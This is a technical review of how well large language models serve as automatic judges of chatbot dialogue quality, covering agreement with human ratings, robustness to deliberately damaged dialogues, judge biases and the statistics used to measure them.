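When a model's ratings agree well with people's on one dataset, the cause may be the model, the prompt or the dialogues. Four studies from 2023 helped separate these causes by testing several models on several datasets. The study with the most models took many of its labels from GPT-4, so its results call for more caution than those of the others.

### Instruction tuning, size and training data

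A language model that has only learned to predict text is not used to following requests. *Instruction tuning* trains it further on examples of instructions with good responses. Huynh, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*, compared models with and without this training on FED. They showed each model three rated conversations as examples and asked it to rate another. The score was the average of the model's three most likely ratings, weighted by probability. (The paper calls the weights log-probabilities, but these would give the least likely rating the most weight, so this is presumably a slip.)

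The table shows average Spearman correlations with human ratings, calculated from the published figures for each aspect and for overall quality:

| Model | Parameters | Instruction-tuned | Turn level | Dialogue level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 6.7 billion | No | 0.315 | 0.462 |
| OPT | 30 billion | No | 0.297 | 0.529 |
| TNLGv2 | 6.7 billion | No | 0.275 | 0.555 |
| TNLGv2 | 530 billion | No | 0.356 | 0.610 |
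| Flan-T5 | 3 billion | Yes | 0.379 | 0.578 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | Yes | 0.423 | 0.642 |

Flan-T5 did slightly better at turn level than TNLGv2, which has over 170 times as many parameters. Flan-T5's lead was larger on eight sets of ratings from the DSTC10 competition, where it averaged 0.470 without any examples and TNLGv2 averaged 0.336 with four.

The choice of examples mattered more than model size. Huynh and colleagues picked the three example conversations from FED by hand to cover a wide range of ratings. With random examples, the large TNLGv2's dialogue-level average fell from 0.610 to 0.483, well below the small version's average with the hand-picked examples. The figures in the table are therefore not comparable with those of a judge that receives only instructions.

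Zhang and colleagues compared 30 models without giving them examples, and found that instruction tuning usually helped. Tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to produce Alpaca raised the average Pearson correlation from 0.075 to 0.326 at turn level and from 0.161 to 0.525 at dialogue level. But Vicuna, a tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, did worse than the original at turn level (0.296 against 0.353), while Tulu, tuned from the same model, reached 0.444. Zhang and colleagues attribute Tulu's success to its more varied instructions. Doubling model size helped less consistently. It raised LLaMA 2's turn-level average only from 0.200 to 0.216, and lowered Vicuna's dialogue-level average from 0.441 to 0.415.

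Training for dialogue evaluation itself can make up for a small size. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *xDial-Eval*, collected human ratings of 14,930 responses and 8,691 conversations from 18 English datasets. They had the texts translated by machine into nine other languages and kept the original ratings. They then tested evaluators on the relevance of responses and the coherence of conversations. These are average Pearson correlations over the ten languages:

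| Evaluator | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.064 | 0.121 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.218 | 0.336 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.424 | 0.376 |
| Small encoder trained for the aspect | 0.431 | 0.358 |
| LLaMA 2 after training on both aspects | 0.465 | 0.386 |
| Average of the encoder and trained LLaMA 2 | 0.489 | 0.422 |

An encoder is a model that represents text as numbers but does not generate text. The encoders here had at most 550 million parameters and, like DynaEval, learned from real and damaged dialogues. One of them matched ChatGPT on relevance. ChatGPT's correlation with human ratings of relevance ranged from 0.471 in English to 0.346 in Hindi. Translation may explain part of the difference, since bilingual raters also gave the Hindi translations the lowest marks.

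### Commercial and open models on human ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 itself only on human ratings, since it had supplied the other labels. They did the same for the best of the other models, with these average Pearson correlations:

| Model | Turn level | Dialogue level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.564 | 0.669 |
| ChatGPT | 0.479 | 0.627 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.452 | 0.597 |
| Tulu | 0.361 | 0.595 |
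| Chimera | 0.354 | 0.573 |

The commercial models have a clear lead at turn level. At dialogue level, Google's PaLM-2 is only 0.002 ahead of Tulu, an open model. All the dialogue-level figures come from FED's 125 conversations, so even GPT-4's lead is uncertain. For overall quality, GPT-4 reached 0.744 and Tulu 0.681. If the two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.8, the Williams test would give a *p*-value of about 0.10 for this difference.

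The scoring method also differed. The commercial models wrote numerical ratings. The open models did not reliably write usable ratings, so Zhang and colleagues asked them a question about each aspect and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Some of the gap may come from this difference rather than from the models' ability to judge dialogue.

GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was highest for relevance (0.704) and coherence (0.760), and lowest for the specificity of responses (0.342) and the diversity of conversations (0.534). Zhang and colleagues named interestingness and understandability as the weak points at turn level, but they based this on their main results, which include GPT-4's labels. In those results, ChatGPT's correlation for specificity was 0.578, its second-highest at turn level, but on human ratings it was 0.408, its lowest.

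### GPT-4's ratings as the standard

The main average for each aspect covers six datasets, giving 30 combinations of dataset and aspect at turn level and another 30 at dialogue level. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for 13 of the turn-level combinations and 25 of the dialogue-level ones. The main dialogue-level averages therefore mostly measure agreement with GPT-4.

A model can agree with GPT-4 because both recognise good dialogue or because they share a preference that people don't have. There is reason to suspect the second, since ChatGPT and PaLM-2 received the same prompt as GPT-4, ChatGPT also comes from OpenAI, and Tulu's training data included text written by GPT-4.

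Some of the human ratings that Zhang and colleagues list as missing did exist. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) used the ConTurE dataset, in which three people had rated each of 119 conversations on aspects including coherence, informativeness and diversity. ConTurE is one of the five dialogue-level datasets for which Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to supply every rating.

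Zhang and colleagues defend their choice with a test on FED, which has human ratings for all the aspects. They ranked the models by agreement with people and again by agreement with GPT-4. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was above 0.85 for every aspect except specificity, where it was 0.551. They also report that correlations among GPT-4's five sets of ratings were generally above 0.65, but this shows only that GPT-4 was fairly consistent.

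The test on FED is good evidence that GPT-4's labels can separate strong judges from weak ones. This is fairly easy with these models, because their average turn-level correlations in the main results range from 0.020 to 0.554. The test covers only one dataset, and it does not establish that the correlations are the right size or that GPT-4's labels are accurate enough to show which of two good judges is better.

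*xDial-Eval* makes a wider check possible, because it used human ratings for the same six collections of conversations. The next table compares the English correlations for coherence in the two studies:

| Model | Mostly GPT-4's labels | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.724 | 0.419 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 0.586 | 0.441 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 0.490 | 0.347 |
| Phoenix, 7 billion | 0.480 | 0.312 |
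| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.366 | 0.286 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.341 | 0.190 |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| BLOOM, 7 billion | 0.224 | 0.071 |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, so the defence holds beyond FED. But every correlation is lower with human ratings, and Alpaca replaces ChatGPT in first place.

Noise can explain part of the fall, since averages of five GPT-4 runs are probably less noisy than ratings by a few people. But noisier labels would lower both models' correlations on a dataset by the same proportion, and ChatGPT's fell by 42% while Alpaca's fell by 25%. We would expect ChatGPT's to fall further if it shared some of GPT-4's preferences. The comparison can't prove that it does, because the studies also used different samples of conversations and different prompts for ChatGPT.

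There is a similar reversal on FED. ChatGPT scores higher than Tulu on coherence in the main results (0.724 to 0.659), but Tulu scores higher against FED's human ratings (0.668 to 0.650). A developer could use the main results to rule out weak judges, but would need human ratings to choose among the best ones or to estimate how well a judge agrees with people.

### Averaging several evaluators

Averaging the scores of several evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues averaged the three best open models for each aspect. At dialogue level, the combined scores had an average correlation of 0.643, almost the same as ChatGPT's 0.644. At turn level, they had 0.496, compared with ChatGPT's 0.554. The individual models averaged only about 0.58 at dialogue level and 0.43 at turn level. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the three models using the same data they later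 used to test the combination, which favours the combination. Many of the labels again came from GPT-4.

The DSTC11 competition, described by Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues, offers a fairer test because entrants did not have the human ratings of the test dialogues. Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*, won most of it by combining GPT-3.5 with encoders. They had trained the encoders to recognise scrambled sentences, replies that don't fit the conversation and engaging posts on Reddit. They asked GPT-3.5, in a one-line prompt, to score each aspect from 1 to 5. They then averaged the scores, giving more weight to those that had correlated well with human ratings of other dialogues.

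The table shows average Spearman correlations in the multilingual part of the competition. The dialogue-level averages are recalculated without Spanish, which had only three conversations.

| Evaluator | Responses in three languages | Conversations in English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and encoders | 0.488 | 0.624 |
| GPT-3.5, weighted average of its scores | 0.462 | 0.598 |
| GPT-3.5, score for the aspect itself | 0.454 | 0.545 |
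| Encoders only | 0.359 | 0.516 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.184 | 0.353 |

Adding the encoders gave only slightly better results than GPT-3.5 alone. Mendonça and colleagues say they had spent months on the encoders and about a day on the prompts.

The weights also suggest that GPT-3.5 did not separate the aspects well. Its relevance score was about as useful as its grammar score for predicting people's grammar ratings, with weights of 0.242 and 0.258. Mendonça and colleagues also found that whenever GPT-3.5 and people differed by more than three points, GPT-3.5 gave the lower rating. In one case, it gave 1 out of 5 for appropriateness to a reply about tennis racquets that people rated 4.7, apparently because the reply contained the word "weed".

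The competition's other part tested English dialogues that the organisers had reworded. The same system ranked first at turn level, with a correlation of 0.489, but at dialogue level it reached only 0.303, and no entrant beat the baseline's 0.480. The baseline combines a response's similarity to the previous message with its probability under a language model. With only 59 conversations, a correlation of 0.48 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.66.

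### Later comparisons

By 2024, the lead of commercial models over open ones had shrunk. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. Across tasks with graded ratings, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 with human judgments. The open models Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.44 and 0.43, and Google's commercial Gemini 1.5 also had 0.43. The specialised open judge Themis also came close to GPT-4 on Topical-Chat.

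Large differences between datasets remained. These are the results on the four sets of graded dialogue ratings:

| Ratings | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mixtral 8x22B | Gemini 1.5 | One person with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Switchboard | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| PersonaChat | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

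GPT-4o's correlation of 0.26 on Topical-Chat is surprisingly low, because G-Eval with the older GPT-4 had reached 0.588 on ratings from the same source. The difference is partly due to prompting. Bavaresco and colleagues mostly reused the instructions written for people and took one answer per item, while G-Eval averaged 20. They also seem to have used a small part of the data, because they report that correlations on this set were generally not significant, and 0.26 would be highly significant on 300 responses. A published correlation can therefore depend on the prompting method and the data sample as well as the model.

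Bavaresco and colleagues found that no model was best at rating every quality, and that all models' ratings of engagingness correlated weakly with human ratings. Asking models to reason before answering did not reliably help. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a model against human ratings for the particular task before using it as a judge.

The DSTC12 competition, described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested judges on newer chatbots and less familiar aspects. In late 2024, students talked to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and rated their own conversations on ten aspects, such as empathy, trust and curiosity. Entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers' baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that rated all the aspects in one reply, had the best average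 correlation on the 120 test conversations, at 0.168.

Even 0.168 is flattering, because the organisers ignored minus signs. They did this in case entrants had reversed a scale, but it also rewards a judge that ranks conversations in the wrong order. An evaluator that scored 120 conversations at random would be expected to get about 0.07. Restoring the signs changes the order of the entries:

| Evaluator | Official method | With minus signs |
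|---|---|---|
| Baseline, prompted Llama 3 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| Elizabeth and colleagues, prompted models | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Elizabeth and colleagues, trained encoder | 0.146 | 0.126 |
| Second team, prompted Qwen 2.5 | 0.136 | 0.090 |

The 395-million-parameter encoder then matches the baseline. Prompting comfortably beat trained encoders at DSTC11 in 2023, but this result suggests that the advantage does not hold for every small model and every aspect.

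The encoder's correlation for relevance also fell from 0.79 on the conversations that Elizabeth and colleagues had set aside for validation to −0.10 on the test conversations. They suspect overfitting, and point out that the human ratings were on different scales in the two sets. The validation ratings for relevance were on a scale of 0 to 100, but most were between 6 and 10, which suggests that raters had used more than one scale. If so, the encoder could have done well on the validation set just by recognising which collection a conversation came from.

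These results are weak evidence about how good LLM judges can be. The models were small, each conversation had only one rater, and some aspects, such as skill, talent and capability, are hard to tell apart. The baseline did much better on overall quality (0.377) and repetition (0.385) than on trust (−0.112).

The organisers also found that all the automatic evaluators favoured the conversations with Mistral's chatbot, while the students ranked it significantly lower. Random noise in single ratings would not explain this disagreement, and averaging the evaluators' ratings would not have corrected it, because they all favoured the same chatbot. Mendonça and colleagues think the disagreement is probably why correlations were so much lower on the test conversations than on the earlier ones.

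## Whether judges notice deliberately damaged dialogue

A correlation summarises how well a judge agrees with people over a whole set of dialogues, so the judge's scores for a rare fault have little effect on it. Suppose a judge agrees exactly with people on 99% of responses, and the chatbot contradicts itself in the other 1%. People rate those contradictory responses two standard deviations below average, but the judge rates them one standard deviation above. The judge's Pearson correlation with people is still about 0.95, although it misses every contradiction.

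Researchers can test whether a judge notices a particular fault by adding it to a text and checking which scores fall, as Hu, Gao and colleagues did with summaries and other texts. This requires no new human ratings, as long as the damaged version really is worse.

Some early tests used irrelevant replies that share words with the conversation, which *DRE* (2025) calls adversarial negative responses. An example is replying "The Titanic sank in the Atlantic" to a user who says that a cake sank in the middle. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) reports that trained evaluators of the time accepted most such replies as relevant. LLM-based evaluators have done better, and in *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024) they agreed with human ratings of such replies more closely than the other existing methods compared.

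### The robustness ratio

Zhang and colleagues tested seven of their 30 models on 14 kinds of damage, each aimed at one or two aspects. Let *q* be the judge's score for the original on the targeted aspect, and *p* its score for the damaged version. The judge passes if the score falls by more than a threshold *θ*, and the robustness ratio is its pass rate over *N* items:

*R* = (number of items with *q* − *p* > *θ*) / *N*

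The threshold is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the kind of damage. The damaged responses came from human conversations in DailyDialog and PersonaChat. For most of the dialogue-level tests, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 good conversations from FED and damaged each one five times. The table shows pass rates for four of the models:

| Damage | *θ* | PaLM-2 | ChatGPT | Tulu | LLaMA-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
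| Random response | 0.3 | 62.3% | 39.1% | 41.9% | 42.9% |
| Response contradicts the context | 0.2 | 52.9% | 10.2% | 52.3% | 52.9% |
| Part of the response repeated | 0.2 | 12.7% | 13.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| **Average, turn level** | | 40.1% | 22.5% | 25.8% | 25.7% |
| Messages in random order | 0.2 | 44.0% | 53.5% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| One message from another conversation | 0.1 | 49.0% | 73.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% |
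| A speaker contradicts an earlier statement | 0.1 | 36.5% | 7.5% | 64.5% | 53.5% |
| Chatbot repeats parts of its own messages | 0.1 | 23.0% | 9.5% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| **Average, dialogue level** | | 34.9% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 38.6% |

No model passed more than 14% of the time on repetition within a response. ChatGPT was good at detecting out-of-place messages but nearly always missed contradictions. At dialogue level, ChatGPT had a higher average correlation than LLaMA-2-Chat in the main results (0.644 against 0.522) but a much lower average pass rate. Across all seven models, the Spearman correlation between these two averages is 0.32 at turn level and 0.29 at dialogue level, though seven models are too few to estimate it well.

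Some of the failures may be reasonable. Repetition was supposed to make responses less understandable, but "Have you baked anything before before before?" is still understandable, though odd. Similarly, swapping pronouns need not make a response less relevant. Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings of the damaged versions, so it is unclear whether people would have scored them lower. The failures on random responses and shuffled conversations are stronger evidence against the judges, because this damage almost always makes the dialogue worse.

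### What the threshold measures

A judge can fail this test even if it always scores the original higher. Suppose two judges score four replies before and after damage, and the threshold is 0.2 (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Judge A, original | Judge A, damaged | Judge B, original | Judge B, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
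| 3 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Judge A scores every original above every damaged reply, but no gap exceeds 0.15, so its robustness ratio is 0. Judge B scores the damaged reply higher in two of the four pairs and has a ratio of 0.5. Doubling the gaps between judge A's scores would raise its ratio from 0 to 1 but would not change its Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with human ratings.

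This probably happened in the real test. Chimera, Baize and WizardLM failed all 200 attempts with shuffled conversations and all 200 with conversations containing a message from elsewhere. Yet their coherence scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.57 to 0.58 in the main results. If their scores had varied widely at random, some would have fallen by more than the threshold, so they must have stayed within a narrow range.

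The threshold may also have been stricter for some models than others. The open models' scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, while ChatGPT and PaLM-2 gave ratings from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention converting them to a common scale. If they did not, a threshold of 0.3 was 30% of the range for LLaMA-2-Chat but only 7.5% for ChatGPT. In that case, LLaMA-2-Chat's lead at dialogue level is more impressive than it looks. Comparing ChatGPT with PaLM-2 is fairer, since both had the same prompt and scale.

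Combining aspects into one score can further reduce the effect of a fault. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that use software tools, an LLM judge scores five aspects in steps of 0.25, and correctness makes up 30% of the total. An error that lowers only correctness, by one step, reduces the total by 0.075, which is less than any of Zhang and colleagues' thresholds.

One remedy is to divide each drop in score by the standard deviation of the judge's scores on ordinary dialogues. Another is to count how often the damaged version scores lower, ignoring by how much. The size of the drop still matters to a developer who rejects every response below a fixed score.

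### Twenty bad replies to each conversation

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, used the second approach. They took 100 conversations from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat, each with a reply by a person, and automatically generated up to 20 bad replies of four types:

- **Speaker tags:** the person's reply with a label such as "user:" in front.
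- **Static responses:** the same phrase for every conversation, such as "Hello" or "I don't know".
- **Ungrammatical responses:** the person's reply with words removed, repeated or reordered, or without punctuation.
- **Repeated context:** a copy of the previous message, alone or before the person's reply, or, in Topical-Chat only, a copy of the supplied fact.

An attack succeeds if the bad reply scores at least as high as the one a person wrote. Vasselli and colleagues planned to test three kinds of evaluator but dropped DialogRPT, which learned from reactions to Reddit posts, because its correlation with human ratings of overall quality was only 0.016 on DailyDialog and 0.184 on Topical-Chat. They tested the other two, UniEval and an LLM prompt, and tried the prompt with four models. The prompt's "direct" version uses the ratings as written, and its "weighted" version uses G-Eval's probability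 weighting.

| Evaluator | DailyDialog, Kendall | DailyDialog, attacks that succeed | Topical-Chat, Kendall | Topical-Chat, attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.349 | 23% | 0.487 | 1% |
| Llama 2, direct | 0.418 | 23% | 0.445 | 10% |
| Llama 2, weighted | 0.393 | 15% | 0.460 | 9% |
| Mixtral, direct | 0.514 | 23% | 0.440 | 6% |
| Mixtral, weighted | 0.488 | 17% | 0.452 | 3% |
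| GPT-3.5, direct | 0.508 | 17% | 0.473 | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.488 | 12% | 0.474 | 3% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.562 | 10% | 0.616 | 1% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.526 | 3% | 0.590 | 1% |

The evaluators' ranking by correlation with people partly matches their ranking by resistance to attack. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.54 on DailyDialog and 0.71 on Topical-Chat, and GPT-4o does best on both measures. But on DailyDialog, every LLM's direct version correlates better with people, while its weighted version is harder to fool.

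Ties explain much of this difference, because they count as successful attacks and are common in direct ratings. Adding a speaker tag to a reply succeeded 27% of the time against direct GPT-4o but only 3% against the weighted version. Giving "agent: I was thinking about getting a soda" the same score as the reply without the tag is a fairly harmless mistake. Preferring "Hello" to a real answer would be worse, and GPT-4o almost never did that.

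UniEval has a more serious weakness with replies that repeat the context. On DailyDialog, it scored them at least as high as the person's reply 76% of the time, so a chatbot could do well by answering "What did you want to drink?" with the same question. Vasselli and colleagues point out that many evaluators are trained with replies from other conversations as examples of irrelevance, and a copy of the previous message does not resemble those. The rate was only 4% on Topical-Chat, which has replies about three times as long and also supplied UniEval's training data.

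Two judges can correlate almost equally well with human ratings and still differ widely in a specific weakness. On DailyDialog, a GPT-4 preview version from January 2024 and GPT-4o had correlations of 0.560 and 0.562 with overall human ratings, but adding "user:" to the reply fooled the preview version 86% of the time and GPT-4o 39% of the time.

### Faults planted in longer conversations

More recent tests use subtler damage. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about the same document, with one flaw in one turn of the worse conversation. The two conversations are worded differently throughout, so a judge can't find the flaw just by spotting where they differ. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types of flaw that turn contains.

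The 21 judges included leading models from spring 2026. Tang and colleagues gave judges and conversation pairs ratings on one scale, as in chess, so that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

The easiest flaws to identify were invented answers and unnecessary refusals, with a median rating of 849. The hardest was a failure to ask what an ambiguous question meant, at 1525. Putting these medians into the formula gives the following chances:

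| Judge | Rating | Invented answer | Failure to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | Over 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 762 | 38% | 1% |

The best judge is therefore very good at this task, but a capable model can still miss half the cases of a particular flaw. The weakest judges often picked the wrong label and called far too many flaws "evasion". Four rewritten prompts failed to bring Opus 4.7 up to the level of its predecessor. The figures exclude the hardest 5% of pairs, where the labels were least reliable. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found that 17 were ambiguous or mislabelled.

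In a separate test on 100 pairs, judges scored each conversation on its own from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points above the flawed ones, but the gap was below 1 point for the three weakest judges. A developer screening single conversations with one of those three could easily miss a drop that small.

Shil and Samui (2026) report in *SKG-Eval* that GPT-4o detected contradictions and changes of topic better when it could read the earlier conversation. Its F1 score, which balances missed faults against false alarms, rose from 47.8% to 60.4%. But they used only six constructed conversations and were promoting a rival evaluator. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. They give a Kendall correlation of 0.73 between an LLM judge's scores for six chatbots and people's ranking, but the scores they print yield 0.33.

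Small judges can miss violations of the exact criterion they were asked to check. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a model write one response that met a given criterion and another that violated it, then asked Qwen2.5-7B separately whether each response met the criterion. The judge was right about both in 37.7% of 493 pairs, wrong about both in 17.8% and gave the same verdict twice in the rest. Random guessing would give 25%, 25% and 50%.

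Judges can also misjudge repairs. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised deliberately corrupted answers with or without a user's feedback. The judges often preferred the revisions made without feedback, even though they fixed fewer of the errors.

### Length, position and a judge's own writing

Judges may also react to features that have little to do with quality. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken conversations, reports a 17.3% preference for longer responses among LLM judges and a 12.9% preference among people. Gemini 2.5 Pro also favoured the first response by 4.7%, while people showed almost no such preference.

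In *Polyrating* (2024), a method for rating language models, repetitive text lowered a model's rating by 4 points when people judged it but raised it by 9 when LLMs did. A judge with this preference would tend to miss the repetition in Zhang and colleagues' test.

A judge may also score conversations differently if it wrote them. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd place among the judges and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so favouring its own text would not help a judge choose between them. The judge may instead be better at recognising flaws written the way it would write them.

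In Zhang and colleagues' test, by contrast, ChatGPT wrote the damaged version but not the original for five of the eight dialogue-level comparisons, so a preference for its own writing would lower its score. It passed those five 9% of the time on average, compared with 30% for PaLM-2. Such a preference might explain part of the gap, but not ChatGPT's 7.5% pass rate on dialogues in which speakers contradict themselves, because people wrote those contradictions.

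## Whether the results carry over to present-day chatbots

Many published correlations between judges and people, including those on FED and the USR ratings, concern chatbots that hardly anyone would use today. A judge that could tell good responses from bad ones in those datasets may not be able to do so for a chatbot that rarely makes obvious mistakes.

### The case against the older test sets

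Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, argue that the standard sets of ratings have become too easy. Older chatbots often wrote ungrammatical, vague or off-topic replies, and a judge can reach a good correlation just by noticing these faults. In one FED conversation, for example, someone mentions chatting with clients online, and the other speaker asks what kind of service they provide. The chatbot Mitsuku replied, "Is there only one?" GPT-4 gave this an overall score of 2 out of 5, compared with 5 for a reply by Claude 3 Haiku and 4 for one by Llama 3. The low score for Mitsuku is not evidence that GPT-4 was right to prefer Claude's reply to Llama's, and developers now have to make choices of this second kind.

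The aspects are also dated. Many of the older sets rate fluency and relevance, but nearly all recent chatbots do well on both. Mendonça and colleagues suspect that the instructions made raters too generous towards relevant replies that contained contradictions or false statements. If so, a judge that missed those faults would have agreed with the raters. Mendonça and colleagues recommend testing judges on coherence and common sense instead, and in languages besides English. They concede that asking which of two replies is better avoids most of these problems, although it gives less detail about each reply.

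### One hundred dialogues by GPT-3.5

To support the argument, they took the first 100 test dialogues from SODA, a collection of short everyday conversations in which GPT-3.5 wrote both speakers' lines. GPT-3.5 is itself old now, but it writes far more fluently than Mitsuku. Three annotators from their laboratory, two of them authors of the paper, marked whether each dialogue was fluent, coherent and consistent with common sense. They also rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Four models then judged the same dialogues. The table shows their correlations with the annotators' combined judgements, which are point-biserial for coherence and common sense and Spearman for overall quality:

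| Prompt and model | Coherence | Common sense | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.228 | 0.043 | 0.272 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.175 | 0.435 | 0.379 |
| LLM-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.244 |
| LLM-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.249 | 0.405 | 0.381 |
| Annotators' instructions, GPT-3.5 | 0.272 | 0.335 | 0.186 |
| Annotators' instructions, GPT-4 | 0.166 | 0.344 | 0.378 |
| Annotators' instructions, Llama 3 8B | 0.116 | 0.021 | 0.195 |
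| Annotators' instructions, Llama 3 70B | 0.272 | 0.021 | 0.212 |

Fluency is missing because the annotators found no fluency faults in any dialogue, which leaves its correlation undefined. For overall quality, the best correlation was 0.381 (approximate 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.54), compared with 0.71 (0.60 to 0.80) for FED's conversations in the LLM-Eval paper. The intervals don't overlap, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

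Noise in the human ratings partly explains the judges' low correlations. The paper describes agreement between annotators as high because each annotator's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the mean of all three. But that mean apparently includes the annotator's own rating, so 0.74 implies a correlation of only about 0.33 between two annotators. Even a perfect judge would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.77 with the mean rating, and the best judge was still far below that.

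In one example of what the judges missed, a speaker plans to move back to their home country, then reassures their partner that they are not "moving to different countries", and later invites the partner to visit them there. The annotators marked the dialogue as incoherent and gave it 2 out of 5, while GPT-4 identified no fault and gave it 5.

In another case, the judge may have used knowledge the annotators lacked. It marked down a dialogue about patenting a newly invented catalytic converter because catalytic converters already exist. The annotators had not considered this, so the judge's objection counted as an error. Mendonça and colleagues point out that judges might be especially useful where raters lack such knowledge, but using it lowers their correlation with those raters.

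### Rare faults, precision and recall

The annotators found 12 incoherent dialogues. Prompted with the annotators' instructions, GPT-4 flagged six dialogues as incoherent, two of them correctly. GPT-3.5 flagged one, correctly. GPT-4 found twice as many of the incoherent dialogues, but its correlation with the annotators is lower.

When people and the judge both give yes-or-no answers, Pearson's coefficient depends on four counts. Let *a* be the number of faulty dialogues that the judge flags, *b* the sound ones it flags, *c* the faulty ones it misses and *d* the sound ones it passes. Then

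*r* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

The correlation for GPT-4 is (2 × 84 − 4 × 10) / √(6 × 94 × 12 × 88), or 0.166. For GPT-3.5, it is (1 × 88 − 0 × 11) / √(1 × 99 × 12 × 88), or 0.272. GPT-3.5 has the higher correlation because it raised no false alarms. Llama 3 70B also has a correlation of 0.272, so it may have flagged just one dialogue too. A developer who chose the judge with the highest correlation could easily get one that misses 11 of the 12 faults.

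Precision and recall make the difference visible. *Precision* is the share of flagged dialogues that really are faulty, and *recall* is the share of faulty dialogues that the judge flags. The *F1 score* combines them into one number, which is high only if both are high:

precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

recall = *a* / (*a* + *c*)

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

The next table compares the two models with a judge that never flags anything:

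| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Judge that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 89% | 88% |
| Correlation | 0.166 | 0.272 | Undefined |
| Precision | 0.33 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| Recall | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0 |

GPT-4 ranks first by F1, but by accuracy it ranks below a judge that flags nothing. Neither model is good enough to rely on. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which doesn't suit every use. A developer can accept false alarms to gain recall if a person will check each flagged dialogue, but false alarms do more harm if the chatbot automatically withholds flagged replies.

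Twelve faults are too few for firm conclusions about either model. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's recall runs from about 2% to 48%. Measuring a recall near 50% to within about 14 percentage points requires 50 faulty dialogues. At SODA's rate of 12%, people would have to read about 420 dialogues to find 50. If a better chatbot were incoherent in only 2% of dialogues, they would have to read 2,500 dialogues.

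### Restriction of range

A correlation can also fall because the dialogues have become more alike. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a dialogue plus a random error. If the judge's correlation with true quality is *r* on one set, and the standard deviation of quality on another set is *k* times as large, the new correlation is

*r*′ = *kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²)

If *r* is 0.70 and the spread of quality halves, the correlation falls to 0.35 / √(0.51 + 0.1225), or about 0.44. The judge's errors are the same size as before, but they are larger relative to the differences between dialogues. Statisticians call this effect *restriction of range*.

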